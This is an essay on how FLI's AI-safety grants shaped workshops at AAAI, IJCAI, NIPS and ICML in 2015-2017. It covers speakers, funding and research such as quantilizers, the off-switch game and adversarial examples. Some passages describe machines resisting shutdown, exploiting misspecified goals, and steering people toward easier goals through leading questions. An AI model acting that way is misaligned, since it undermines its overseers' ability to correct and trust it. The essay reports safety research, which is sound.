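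FLI's member of the organising committee was Richard Mallah, a volunteer who also worked full-time at a software company. Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016) thank him in *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* for putting together the afternoon. The morning had seven talks and six posters, all chosen from submitted papers. The afternoon was for FLI's grantees, who took part because they held grants and did not have to compete with the other submissions.

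The Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), the workshop schedule FLI posted in January, lists an introduction by Tegmark and Mallah followed by 13 grantee talks. The introduction and first ten talks were scheduled for two hours in total, leaving each speaker ten or twelve minutes. The 13 grants totaled $2.39 million, about half of the money FLI had awarded to research projects. Four days after the workshop, Conn's *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (2016) named 11 people who had spoken.

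| Grantee on the schedule | Subject | Grant | In Conn's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaj Sotala | Teaching AI human values through concepts | $20,000 | Not named |
| Vincent Conitzer | Building ethics into AI | $200,000 | Named |
| Fuxin Li | When a deep network will be wrong | $121,642 | Named |
| Francesca Rossi | Ethical principles in collective decisions | $275,000 | Named |
| Bas Steunebrink | Experience-based AI | $196,650 | Named |
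| Manuela Veloso | Explanations for complex AI systems | $200,000 | Named |
| Brian Ziebart | Safer inductive learning | $134,247 | Named |
| Percy Liang | Detecting failures in AI systems | $255,160 | Jacob Steinhardt named |
| Benja Fallenstein | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 | Nate Soares named |
| Paul Christiano | Counterfactual human oversight | $50,000 | Named |
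| Stuart Russell | Value alignment | $342,727 | Not named |
| Stefano Ermon | Reliable reasoning about probabilities | $250,000 | Named |
| Benjamin Rubinstein | Security of machine learning | $98,532 | Named |

Steinhardt could stand in for Liang because they were working together on research that FLI's grant supported. Soares was MIRI's executive director and had written "Corrigibility" with Fallenstein, so he could take Fallenstein's place. Sotala and Russell may not have spoken, or Conn may have left them out, since she offered her 11 names as examples. Albrecht and colleagues put the number at "a dozen or so", which fits either count.

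The records also differ on who sat on the closing panel. Albrecht and colleagues list Russell, Conitzer, David Parkes, Liang, Ermon and Rubinstein, as on the schedule. The caption of a photograph Conn published of the panel lists only three of those six, along with Rossi, Soares, Dietterich and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had spoken that morning. Conn's version is surely right, and the names in the official report probably came from the schedule. The error is small, but counts of who took part in these workshops may contain similar ones if they are based on programs printed in advance.

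### What the grantees presented

Li and Rubinstein had the results that people could use soonest. Image-recognition software learns from enormous collections of pictures, but someone can make it misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Conn reports that Li was looking for different ways for machines to recognise images, which would limit such errors. Rubinstein studied how small changes to a picture of one person's face can make a system mistake it for someone else's, which is a problem for security systems that rely on faces.

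Christiano's talk was about systems much more capable than these. The Future of Life Institute published a summary of his project when it announced the grants. A person can keep a machine safe by approving each of its decisions, but this becomes more limiting and expensive as the machine improves. An unsupervised machine may pursue a badly specified goal. Christiano proposed a compromise in which the machine does what its operator would have done if consulted. The oversight is "counterfactual" because the consultation usually doesn't take place. He saw two difficulties. The machine might predict the operator wrongly and do harm. Some decisions would also be too complicated for the operator to judge without help, so even a perfect prediction would be of little use.

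Conitzer, of Duke University, wanted machines to make moral judgments. Most AI systems that evaluate decisions consider only the consequences, whereas people also care about rights, promises, motives and family roles. Conitzer's team planned to use moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning to find out which of these factors influence people. They would then use game theory to decide how a machine should weigh them. People could compare their own judgments with the system's and notice where they had been biased or had overlooked something. However, a system that learns from people's judgments will also learn their biases unless somebody decides which judgments to discard.

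Rossi's project was about decisions that several people or machines make together. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* describes it as a study of how to specify ethical laws through constraints. A constraint rules out an option no matter how many people want it, while a preference only affects how the option ranks. This distinction matters in group decisions because a majority may prefer something that no ethical system should allow.

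Ermon's talk was the closest to ordinary computer science. It was about estimating probabilities, such as the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road in front of a self-driving car. Exact methods are too slow for large problems, and faster approximate methods usually have no guaranteed limit on their error. Ermon wanted fast methods that also produced a guarantee of their accuracy. These would be useful whether or not anyone was worried about advanced AI, so another funder might have paid for the work.

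### Quantilizers

FLI's grants had also supported work in the morning session. FLI credits two of the seven talks to its grants, one by Yampolskiy on how AI could become dangerous (through Seth Baum's grant) and one by Jessica Taylor of MIRI (through Fallenstein's). Two posters were connected with the grants, one by Sotala and one by Soares and a colleague. The other nine of the 13 talks and posters have no known connection with the grants.

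Taylor's paper was about what a machine should do when its goal is slightly wrong. A machine that always takes the highest-scoring action will take whatever strange action exploits the mistake, as the robot vacuum cleaner does when it collects the same dirt twice. Taylor proposed a machine that does not always take the highest-scoring action, and called it a quantilizer.

The designer starts with a set of actions, such as those a person might take in the same position, and the probability of each. The machine ranks the actions by how well each is expected to achieve the goal. It then picks at random from the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability. With *q* set at one tenth, it picks from the best tenth of what a person might do.

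The attraction is a guarantee. Picking from a fraction *q* can make any single action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was to begin with. The same limit applies to harm:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the original set of actions

If a person would do something disastrous one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* set to one tenth will do it at most one time in 100,000. The guarantee holds even if nobody can say in advance which actions are disastrous, provided that harm can't be negative. Lowering *q* makes the quantilizer more effective but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also gives little protection if the person's own actions were unsafe, or if a single disaster would be so bad that ten times a tiny risk is too much.

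### The argument over an intelligence explosion

Walsh gave the most contested talk of the day, "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen". The singularity is the point at which an intelligence explosion would begin. According to Conn, Walsh first argued that people know far more than they used to but are no quicker to learn. His example was that a new language takes as much effort to learn as it ever did. Since people have not managed to teach themselves to learn faster, he questioned why anyone should expect machines to do so.

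The second argument was that machines could keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion. Each generation might gain only half as much as the one before. If the first gain is 1, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which stays below 2 no matter how many generations follow.

Audience members objected loudly during and after the talk, giving reasons why an explosion might be likely. Tegmark made them laugh by pointing out that Walsh was arguing it might not happen and they were arguing that it might, which were "two perfectly consistent viewpoints". He added that as long as nobody knows, it is wise to do the research and plan ahead.

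Walsh's first argument is weaker than his second. People can't redesign their brains or add to them, but engineers can rewrite a program and run it on more computers, so the history of human learning is a poor guide to what machines could do. His second argument correctly shows that steady self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, but it gives no reason to think that the gains really would shrink by half each time. Tegmark concedes the point in his reply and bases the case for research on uncertainty alone. He doesn't say how much research a small probability would justify, which was the more useful question for people deciding how to spend $7 million.

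Walsh did think AI posed dangers. He expected machines to surpass people eventually, and he ended the talk with warnings about weapons and lost jobs. But he also used the workshop, which he chaired, to reject one of the main reasons that some of the FLI grantees there gave for their work.

The panelists at the end of the day kept returning to the misuse of AI. They worried about designers who might use it unethically and hackers who might turn a good system to bad purposes. One suggestion was an AI that would help voters find the candidate who best suited their needs, which raised the question of how voters would know that its makers had not secretly set it to favour someone. From the audience, Judy Goldsmith of the University of Kentucky asked whether an AI should be able to feel pain. This led to a long discussion about whether anybody could build such an AI and whether they should.

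### Who paid in Phoenix

Neither Conn nor Albrecht and colleagues report that FLI paid any of the workshop's costs. FLI certainly contributed Mallah's work and speakers, some of whom had other reasons to be in Phoenix. FLI's 2016 report lists five papers by its grantees' teams in the main program of the conference that week. Ermon was an author of two of them, Rossi of another and Rubinstein of a fourth. These three probably had to do little more than arrive early to speak at the workshop.

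The grants still gave Mallah something travel money alone would not have, a list of people with new projects on related subjects and a reason to appear when FLI asked. Walsh could have filled the afternoon with more submitted papers, as he had in Austin, but he would have been unlikely to assemble a dozen funded projects on AI safety, because no single source had funded that many before July 2015. There is therefore strong evidence that the grants affected the afternoon's content, but only weak evidence that the workshop took place because of them.

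### New York, July 2016

The IJCAI workshop, Ethics for Artificial Intelligence, was much more closely connected with a single grant. Three of the four organisers belonged to Wooldridge's code-of-ethics project at Oxford: Wooldridge himself and the philosophers Peter Millican and Paula Boddington. The fourth was Christopher Megone of Leeds. The workshop took place on 9 July 2016, just before the main conference.

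Five of the ten people on the programme committee, which advises on submitted papers, were FLI grantees: Conitzer, Rossi, Russell, Selman and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan. On the workshop's web page, the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers thank FLI for additional funds that paid for bursaries. They give no amount, but say the bursaries went to people "who would not otherwise have been able to attend". This is easy to believe, even though organisers have good reason to be generous when they thank a sponsor, because it is a modest claim about people they had dealt with themselves and IJCAI's workshop fees were an obstacle for some.

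The Oxford team had modelled its project on medicine, where codes of ethics have long guided research. Kumar describes a plan to apply lessons from medicine to medical AI, driverless vehicles and programs that trade on financial markets. The team would also consider whether a code could anticipate risks from superintelligence.

Boddington's own paper explained why the medical model might not transfer to AI. The University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York* lists seven areas in which AI raises distinctive problems, including hype, uncertainty about where the technology is going, and the way AI can replace or extend human agency. A code for AI may also have to cover the behaviour of machines as well as that of the people who make them.

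Boddington developed the point a year later in an interview with Davey (2017), *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*. A professional code assumes that professionals have adequate control over what they provide, so an engineer can't excuse a collapsed building by saying it was unexpected. But many machine learning systems are "black boxes", whose makers can't fully explain how they reach a decision, so a researcher can honestly say that nobody could have foreseen a mistake. Boddington argued that people who can't guarantee control should at least be open with others about how much they know, how much they don't and what the risks are.

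This seems right, though AI differs less from medicine than it first appears. As Boddington acknowledged, doctors prescribe drugs they do not fully understand. Medical codes still work because trials show roughly how often those drugs do harm. A code for AI could likewise require testing where explanation is impossible.

### Eleven talks, five with a connection to the grants

Wellman and a colleague, Uday Rajan, spoke about trading programs, which were one of Oxford's three examples and the subject of Wellman's $200,000 grant. These programs already buy and sell without anyone approving each trade. Wellman and Rajan argued that the programs will initiate more of the work themselves as they become more competent, and that the law and professional norms need to make clear what they may do. They presented finance as a test case for regulating autonomous machines in general, because automation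 has gone further there than in most other fields.

Rossi asked whether computer scientists could describe ethics with the methods they already use to describe preferences. Preferences and ethical theories both rank possible actions. But the two can conflict, and a machine then needs some way to judge the preferences. Rossi suggested "meta-preferences", which rank preferences by how moral they are. The paper was an extended abstract that deliberately left several research questions unanswered, which made it suitable for a workshop.

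Two other talks were less closely connected to the program. Soares discussed how a machine might learn what to value from examples that people have labelled, because a machine that could understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Federico Pistono and Yampolskiy discussed the risk that people might build a harmful AI on purpose, which they thought researchers had neglected in favour of accidents. FLI credits their paper to Baum's grant.

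The other six talks came from outside the program, and some of them challenged ideas behind it. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio thought the public feared uncontrollable AI because people mistook "autonomy" for something like human free will and overlooked the part humans play at every stage of designing and using a machine. Johnson and Verdicchio warned that talking about AI this way could impede AI research.

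Wolfhart Totschnig went further and argued that superintelligence would more likely be a political problem than a technological one. The best-known writers on the subject, including Bostrom, had focused on how to control what such a machine will do. Totschnig's political problem was how to live peacefully with other intelligent agents when each side can hurt the other, and he warned that trying to control them might bring about the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. If Totschnig was right, some of FLI's technical grants addressed the wrong problem. His argument depends on machines being agents that can keep a bargain, and the alignment researchers in the room would have replied that a machine's designers still decide its goals, at least at first.

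Walsh repeated his case against the singularity under a slightly softer title, "The Singularity May Never Be Near". Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson reported early findings that people understand a robot better when they can see how it selects its actions. The lawyers Ugo Pagallo and Kay Firth-Butterfield discussed gaps in the law. Pagallo recommended special zones like Japan's, where people could test robots under lighter rules to learn what the permanent rules should be.

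FLI's money helped people attend a workshop where half the speakers had no stake in FLI's grant program and at least two talks attacked ideas behind it. Grantees held half the seats on the workshop's program committee, so this is decent evidence that they did not use the workshop merely to promote one another.

The project's results came out in 2017. According to the University of Oxford's *Events and News*, the team edited a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*, with an editorial and four papers, and Boddington published *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a book on how to write such a code and why it is hard. Nobody represented the project at FLI's meeting for grantees in Asilomar that January, for reasons beyond Boddington's control, according to the same page. By then the Oxford team had done more for a conference workshop than most grantees had, so attendance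 at FLI's own events is a poor measure of who was building the field.

### San Francisco, February 2017

Walsh chaired the workshop at AAAI for a third time on 4 February 2017, in San Francisco. Boddington had joined the organising committee. The program, AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*, lists no funder and no session reserved for grantees. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California gave an invited talk on using AI for social good. Conitzer and Russell joined the closing panel on how to align machines' values with people's.

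Without a reserved session, the program is easier to compare with the earlier ones. The table counts a talk, poster or paper as connected if at least one author held an FLI grant, belonged to a grantee's team or had written a paper that FLI credited to a grant. For 2015, it counts work by authors who met this test later.

| Program | Talks, posters or papers | Connected with the grants |
|---|---|---|
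| AAAI, January 2015 | 14 | 3 |
| AAAI, February 2016, morning | 13 | 4 |
| IJCAI, July 2016 | 11 | 5 |
| AAAI, February 2017 | 11 | 4 |

The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and grantees helped organise the IJCAI workshop. At AAAI, the share of papers in the ordinary program connected to the grants rose from about a fifth to about a third. Three of the 14 papers in Austin already came from people FLI later funded, so most of this group would probably have submitted papers anyway.

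One of the 2017 papers has a firmer link to a grant. Conitzer and four colleagues presented "Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence", which FLI lists as a product of Conitzer's project. They compared two ways of giving a machine moral judgment, one based on game theory and the other on learning from human decisions. The paper also appeared in the main program of the same conference. Conitzer had described the plan in a ten-minute talk in Phoenix in 2016, and the formal publication followed within a year.

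Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell returned to the off-button problem that MIRI's researchers had been unable to solve in Austin. They looked for a way to give a machine an incentive to leave the button alone, and found that it helps if the machine is unsure what people want. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner is *U*, but doesn't know *U*. It can act, which is worth the average of *U*, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or wait and let the owner decide. An owner who knows *U* will allow the action when *U* is positive and press the button when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero, which is at least as much as either of the other options.

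For example, if the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, going ahead is worth 2 on average, switching off 0 and waiting 5. The robot does best by leaving the button within reach, because the owner's decision gives it information it lacks. It gains less by waiting if the owner makes mistakes, and nothing if it is already certain of *U*. A full version, "The Off-Switch Game", appeared that August in the main program of IJCAI in Melbourne.

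## What did the grants do at the NIPS and ICML conferences?

Machine learning researchers were a harder audience for AI safety than the people who came to Walsh's workshops. They had built the systems that journalists were worrying about, and some of the best known among them thought the worry was premature. Still, FLI or its grantees helped to put on four events at NIPS and ICML between December 2015 and December 2016. Grantees were among the organisers of three, and FLI sponsored three, including the one that no grantee helped organise.

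### Montréal, December 2015

People at NIPS were discussing public fears of AI before FLI had any grants to give. Google had bought DeepMind, and Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, had said of AI that "we are summoning the demon". At the banquet after NIPS in December 2014, Neil Lawrence of the University of Sheffield and a few others talked about what this publicity might do to their research. They differed on which issues mattered most, but they all thought researchers should join the debate, because otherwise someone else would speak for them.

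The conference also had a practical reason to make room for the subject, because big topics such as deep learning threatened to dominate the 2015 meeting. Its committee therefore revived the symposium, a format NIPS had used before and dropped. Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan proposed "Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning", and the committee chose it as one of three symposia.

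Only Weller held an FLI grant, $50,000 to study AI agents that police other AI agents. *NIPS Symposium 2015* (Conn, 2015) describes the other two. Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, also studied how computers would affect the job market. He had organised three NIPS workshops and served as an area chair for the 2014 conference. Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, had advised the makers of the film *Ex Machina*. With only three places available, Osborne's record at NIPS probably helped the proposal more than Weller's grant did.

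The organisers wanted researchers to think about privacy, military robots, jobs and legal liability. According to Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), they thought the field had to take part in public debate "so as not to become the victim of it", as they believed genetic engineering had. Lawrence and the others had reached much the same view at the banquet a year earlier. This argument is more about protecting the field's reputation than preventing a catastrophe.

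FLI co-sponsored the symposium, though it did not say how much it gave. Its people also helped. Conn thanked Mallah for helping to set it up, and the organisers thanked Conn and Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI for help with organising and with the website. FLI's grantees were to receive the call for posters.

The program, as CSER's *Algorithms Among Us* gives it, ran from three in the afternoon until nine at night:

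| Subject | Talks | Panel | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term issues | Dietterich, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ian Kerr | Dietterich, Brynjolfsson, Kerr, Finale Doshi-Velez, Lawrence, Cynthia Dwork | Osborne |
| Whether, how and when human-level AI will arrive | None | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, Shane Legg, Dietterich | Shanahan |
| Research priorities if it does | Bostrom, Liang | LeCun, Ng, Bostrom, Dwork, Liang, Mallah, Legg, Dietterich | Weller |

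Three of the 13 speakers held FLI grants: Dietterich, Bostrom and Liang. All three sat on the research priorities panel with Mallah, and Weller moderated it. Of these five, only Dietterich was on the other two panels. FLI's people therefore had the most influence over the discussion of what researchers should do next, which was the subject closest to FLI's program.

### Who disagreed with whom

Conn and Krakovna wrote detailed accounts of the debate. According to the author's note in HuffPost's *The AI Wars*, Conn grouped the remarks by topic rather than in the order people made them, so readers can't always tell which panel a remark comes from.

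The clearest disagreement was over human-level AI. LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, said he did not know what the phrase meant. He and Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought it was too distant to spend time on, and that research might stall for years or decades before reaching it. Ng was known for comparing worries about human-level AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars, and in Montréal he made the same comparison using Alpha Centauri.

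According to Krakovna's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), Ng's main argument was that even the best forecasters can't predict anything five years ahead, so predictions over longer periods are useless. Shanahan replied that in that case nobody can rule out human-level AI in 20 years either. Shanahan was right, because if the future is that uncertain, Ng had no more basis for calling human-level AI distant than others had for calling it close.

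LeCun also argued that machines would lack the drives that make people harm one another, and said he saw no reason to give them an instinct for self-preservation. But MIRI's "Corrigibility" paper had already explained why a machine might resist being switched off even without such an instinct. Neither Conn nor Krakovna reports that anyone raised this point with LeCun.

Legg, a founder of DeepMind, and Marcus, of New York University, wanted to prepare early. In *The AI Wars*, Conn (2015) quotes Legg as saying that AI safety is "both overblown and underemphasized". Krakovna took this to mean that the dangers are not imminent, though the media suggest they are, and that the research problems deserve much more attention. Legg named several: keeping a system's goals stable, making sure people can interrupt it, containing it, and turning thought experiments like those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*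 into formal problems. Marcus pointed out that AI was already creating security risks without having reached human level.

The speakers divided differently over jobs. Ng, who was relaxed about human-level AI, called unemployment the biggest challenge. LeCun thought the world would cope, as it had after the steam engine. Ng and Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, disagreed, arguing that technology now changes much faster and people can't learn new skills in time. Bostrom thought the arrival of thinking machines would be more like the rise of the human species than the steam engine. But he was unexpectedly cheerful about unemployment itself, pointing out that aristocrats, children and retired people have always managed to enjoy themselves without jobs.

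Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, asked who is to blame when an AI system causes harm. He also raised the case of a person who ignores advice from a system with a mixed record and turns out to be wrong. If courts blame people for ignoring such advice, people will follow it even when they have good reason not to.

Another dispute was about interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a system produces a particular output. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, and that better methods of transferring learning from one task to another would also provide this without making systems less effective. Liang replied that researchers need to explain to everyone else what their systems are doing. LeCun added that even decision trees, which people usually consider transparent, can be hard to understand. Dwork, of Microsoft, said nobody could settle the question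 without a clearer definition of interpretability.

Conn concluded that the speakers disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety, not about whether to do it. This somewhat understates their disagreement. Ng was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it, and if everyone in the field took that view, no one would do safety research.

### Was the symposium a result of Weller's grant?

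Kumar's profile of Weller, published ten months after the symposium, lists two workshops but not the symposium, which Kumar's profile of Dietterich lists as a talk. The omission could be an oversight, since FLI's profiles leave out other events too. But it is consistent with Weller's proposal to spend one year surveying earlier work and building simple models of agents that monitor each other. The proposal mentions conferences and workshops only as places to present the results.

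The documents show that FLI sponsored the symposium and provided three people for it, but there is no good reason to credit the event to Weller's research grant. The grant may have strengthened his ties with FLI, but nothing shows that he needed it to propose the symposium.

A grant did contribute directly to a smaller event at the same conference, a workshop on bounded optimality, or acting well with limited time and computing power. The Future of Life Institute credits one of the workshop's papers to Owain Evans's grant. Evans and two colleagues wanted machines to infer people's goals from their actions, while allowing for the biases that make people act against those goals.

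### New York, June 2016

The workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, held at ICML on 23 June 2016, was much more closely connected to the grants. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists six organisers, and FLI had funded all of them in some way. Dietterich, Liang and Weller had their own research grants. Steinhardt had a grant for the SPARC summer program and also worked on Liang's project. Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor were at MIRI, and FLI credits papers by both of them to Fallenstein's grant. These five grants totalled $843,210.

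Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, the call for papers, asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has worked well in the past will continue to do so. The workshop's questions were about three ways in which it might not. Suppose engineers train a self-driving car on dry roads:

- **Shifted data.** It snows, and the road no longer looks like anything in the training pictures.
- **Adversarial inputs.** Someone puts a sticker on a stop sign so that the car mistakes it for another sign.
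- **A misspecified objective.** The engineers reward the car for short journeys, and it learns to drive too close to the car in front.

Liang's grant was partly for the problem of shifted data. Ordinary training chooses the model with the lowest average error in the conditions that produced the training data. Liang proposed to choose a model by its worst average error across a whole family of conditions:

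robust choice = the model for which (the highest average error in any condition in the family) is lowest

For example, suppose model A makes mistakes 2% of the time on dry roads and 30% in snow, while model B makes mistakes 5% of the time on dry roads and 8% in snow. Training on dry roads alone favours A. If the family includes snow, the robust choice is B, because its worst error rate is 8%, compared with 30% for A. The drawback is that B drives worse on most days, when the roads are dry. Somebody also has to decide which conditions go into the family, and the method gives no guarantee about any they leave out, such as fog.

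A car should also detect when it encounters something it wasn't trained to recognize. Dietterich's team found that standard methods did this badly. They tested a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on types of object missing from its training data. Adding more training data of the same kind made the program more confident that these new objects belonged to one of the types it had been trained on. A deep network trained on photographs made a similar mistake with images from the computer game *NetHack*.

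The call's third theme, after robustness and adaptation, was monitoring. Once a system is in use, there may be nobody checking its answers, so its owners can't count its mistakes. Steinhardt and Liang address this problem in a paper that the Future of Life Institute credits to Liang's grant. Their method assumes that the data has three parts that are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed.

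A simplified case shows why that helps. Three programs each look at a different part of a picture and answer a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. If each is right 90% of the time, any two will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If their accuracy falls to 70%, any two will agree only 58% of the time. As long as the programs do better than guessing, their owners can work out the accuracy from the agreement without knowing any of the right answers. But this only works if the mistakes are independent. If snow fools all three programs in the same way, they will agree and all be wrong.

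According to Kumar's profile of Liang, the workshop covered a wide range of such problems, including attackers who corrupt the training data and attackers who alter the inputs to a finished system. Participants also discussed how to guarantee that a system follows rules about the order of events, such as a rule that a car must never enter a junction before the light turns green. One recommendation was to have a "red team" try to break the system by tampering with its data.

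The profiles of Liang and Dietterich both contain the same statement, word for word, that a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions". This is encouraging, but it should count as one opinion at most, and it came from people who had organised the event.

### Who paid for the ICML workshop

Steinhardt's own award was for a summer school, so it can't explain the support for the workshop that FLI and Open Philanthropy both reported. The best-supported explanation is that FLI sponsored the workshop directly. Open Philanthropy mentioned the workshop among the program's more indirect effects, separately from its assessment of the 37 projects, which also suggests that it was not one of them. Steinhardt's call in April named no sponsor, but FLI may have agreed to pay later. The research grants probably helped too, by covering some of the organisers' time. Kumar's profiles list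 the workshop under the grants of Liang, Dietterich and Weller.

FLI also wrote that it had "co-organized" the workshop, though none of the six official organisers worked for FLI. It may have helped behind the scenes, as it had in Montréal, or it may have been counting its grantees' work as its own.

Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field. Its judgment was not independent, since it disclosed that Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers.

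Related events at the same conference had no known FLI sponsorship. A workshop on human interpretability was held the same day, and one on anomaly detection, Dietterich's subject, the day after. Liang spoke at the interpretability workshop and also helped organise a third workshop that day, on a branch of optimisation. For someone that active, organising a workshop was ordinary professional work, which a grant might encourage but was not needed for.

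### Barcelona, December 2016

The reliability workshop returned at NIPS on 9 December 2016, with different sponsors. Steinhardt, Liang and Weller organised it again, this time with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto. Hadfield-Menell was on Russell's team, so four of the five had some connection with the grants, though Weller's project was meant to last only a year and may already have ended.

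In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) thanked Open Philanthropy, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new Cambridge-linked institute. FLI was not among the sponsors and did not claim credit for the workshop in its annual report. Open Philanthropy and CSER had ties to FLI's program, and some of FLI's centre grant could have reached the workshop through CSER, but no document shows that it did. The safest conclusion is that FLI's grants had supported several of the organisers and that other funders paid for the event.

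CSER said it took part because regular workshops at a leading conference "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. It counted 29 papers at the workshop and described them all as AI safety papers.

The program at NIPS 2016 was broader than that description suggests. D. Sculley presented a checklist for testing machine learning systems before use, and later a tool for finding errors in programs written with Google's TensorFlow software. Mykel Kochenderfer spoke about building and validating an aircraft collision avoidance system, and Ian Goodfellow spoke about adversarial examples. A talk called "Summoning Demons" covered exploitable bugs in machine learning software.

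Yishay Mansour's talk treated unreliable data as a game between an adversary and a predictor. The adversary corrupts the data with one change from a known list, and the predictor tries to give the right answer anyway. Mansour and colleagues found fast, nearly optimal strategies for the predictor, both when the adversary must choose its change before seeing the data and in the harder case where it can see the data first. As with Liang's family of conditions, the guarantee covers only the changes on the list.

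Other papers addressed the long-term problems that had worried FLI from the start. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out three from the workshop.

Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike considered a machine that tries to score well at doing what people want while it is still learning what that is. If one possible goal is easier to score well on than another, the machine has an incentive to steer people toward the easier one, for example by asking a leading question. Armstrong and Leike discussed ways to weaken this incentive.

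A poster by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell examined the harms of making a machine too compliant, the reverse of the off-switch problem. A robot that always lets its owner decide is easier to stop, but it will also carry out its owner's mistakes.

Zachary Lipton and colleagues studied how machines that learn by trial and error can forget their worst mistakes. As a machine gets better at avoiding disasters, it meets fewer of them, and recent experience replaces the old disasters in its training data. Eventually it repeats one. The team added an "intrinsic fear", a separate model that estimates how likely each situation is to lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps. The machine can then avoid dangerous situations without having to repeat the catastrophe. But it must first experience or be shown some catastrophes, which would be unacceptable in a hospital, though not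 in a video game.

### The interpretability workshop

FLI sponsored a different workshop in Barcelona that day, Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, and says it co-organised this one too. The official organisers were Andrew Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands, none of whom held an FLI grant. Kim had helped to organise the ICML workshop on human interpretability that June, so her interest in the subject did not depend on FLI.

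FLI called the event an AI safety workshop, but its organisers, Wilson, Kim and Herlands, presented it in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems* as a way to understand the complex models that had recently done so well at recognising images and speech. In the longer description that NIPS printed, they used the example of a model that predicts crime, arguing that people could design better policies if they could see what it had learned about the causes of crime. Krakovna was doing research on interpretability herself and classed the workshop as near-term safety, which makes FLI's interest easy to understand.

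Doshi-Velez, who had been on the first panel in Montréal, addressed the question Dwork had raised there. She argued that asking for "interpretability" is as vague as asking for "good predictions". People who want good predictions have learned to specify whether they mean high average accuracy or, say, few missed cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed dividing interpretability into distinct goals in the same way, each with its own test.

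Rich Caruana of Microsoft challenged the assumption that an understandable model must be less accurate. His models add up a separate contribution from each fact about a patient:

predicted risk = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(blood pressure) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at, and a few more terms cover pairs of facts that have a joint effect. In a study of pneumonia, the model revealed surprising patterns in the data that had kept earlier, more complex models from being used. Because each pattern had its own term, people could find and remove it. Caruana reported that the model was as accurate as the best models that people could not interpret. This was a practical safety result that did not depend on anyone's views about superintelligence.

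Set side by side, the four events show how loosely FLI's sponsorship matched its research grants:

| Event | Organisers with a link to the grants | FLI sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms Among Us, NIPS 2015 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML 2016 | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS 2016 | 4 of 5 | None known |
| Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, NIPS 2016 | 0 of 3 | Yes |

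The interpretability workshop had no grantees among its organisers, and FLI did not sponsor the reliability workshop in Barcelona, so a complete list has to include both grantee-organised and FLI-sponsored events. Even that list would give little indication of their size. The two Barcelona events were among 50 workshops at a conference of almost 6,000 people, and they ran at the same time, so most people interested in both had to choose.

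### Why "reliability"?

Steinhardt's two calls for papers were about self-driving cars, surgical robots and large systems that people can't easily monitor. The workshops at AAAI and IJCAI had "ethics" in their titles, and speakers there argued openly about the singularity and superintelligence, but neither of Steinhardt's calls used those words. The omission is striking because two of the ICML organisers came from MIRI, whose FLI project was titled "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests" (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*).

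The organisers gave an engineering reason for their subject. In Barcelona they wanted to bring together people from security, causal inference, human-robot interaction and other areas to strengthen "the field of reliability engineering for machine learning systems". They did not explain why they left out superintelligence. Their motive may have been tactical, since Dietterich and Liang had shared a panel with LeCun and Ng in Montréal and knew how part of the NIPS audience felt about the distant future.

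But tactics can't be the whole explanation, because Liang had written to FLI in similar terms when he applied for money. His proposal was about making algorithms "behave predictably in the wild", and Dietterich's was about acting safely when something unexpected happens. FLI wanted to hear about advanced AI, so neither of them needed to hide an interest in it. They seem to have actually been working on reliability.

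Framing the work as reliability also allowed for longer-term questions. The ICML call included the question of how an autonomous agent should act in a radically new situation when it is unsure of its "loss function", the formula that defines its goal. This is close to the question behind the off-switch game, but in terms that machine learning researchers already use. The call also included a promise to keep AI "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes the title of the research agenda from Puerto Rico.

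The call for Barcelona went further and listed value learning (how a machine can learn what people care about) as one of five themes. NIPS's official abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists only the other four. The organisers may have played the topic down for the conference, or they may have written the abstract first and added the topic later. The program included a talk on it by Dragan, called "Learning Reliable Objectives".

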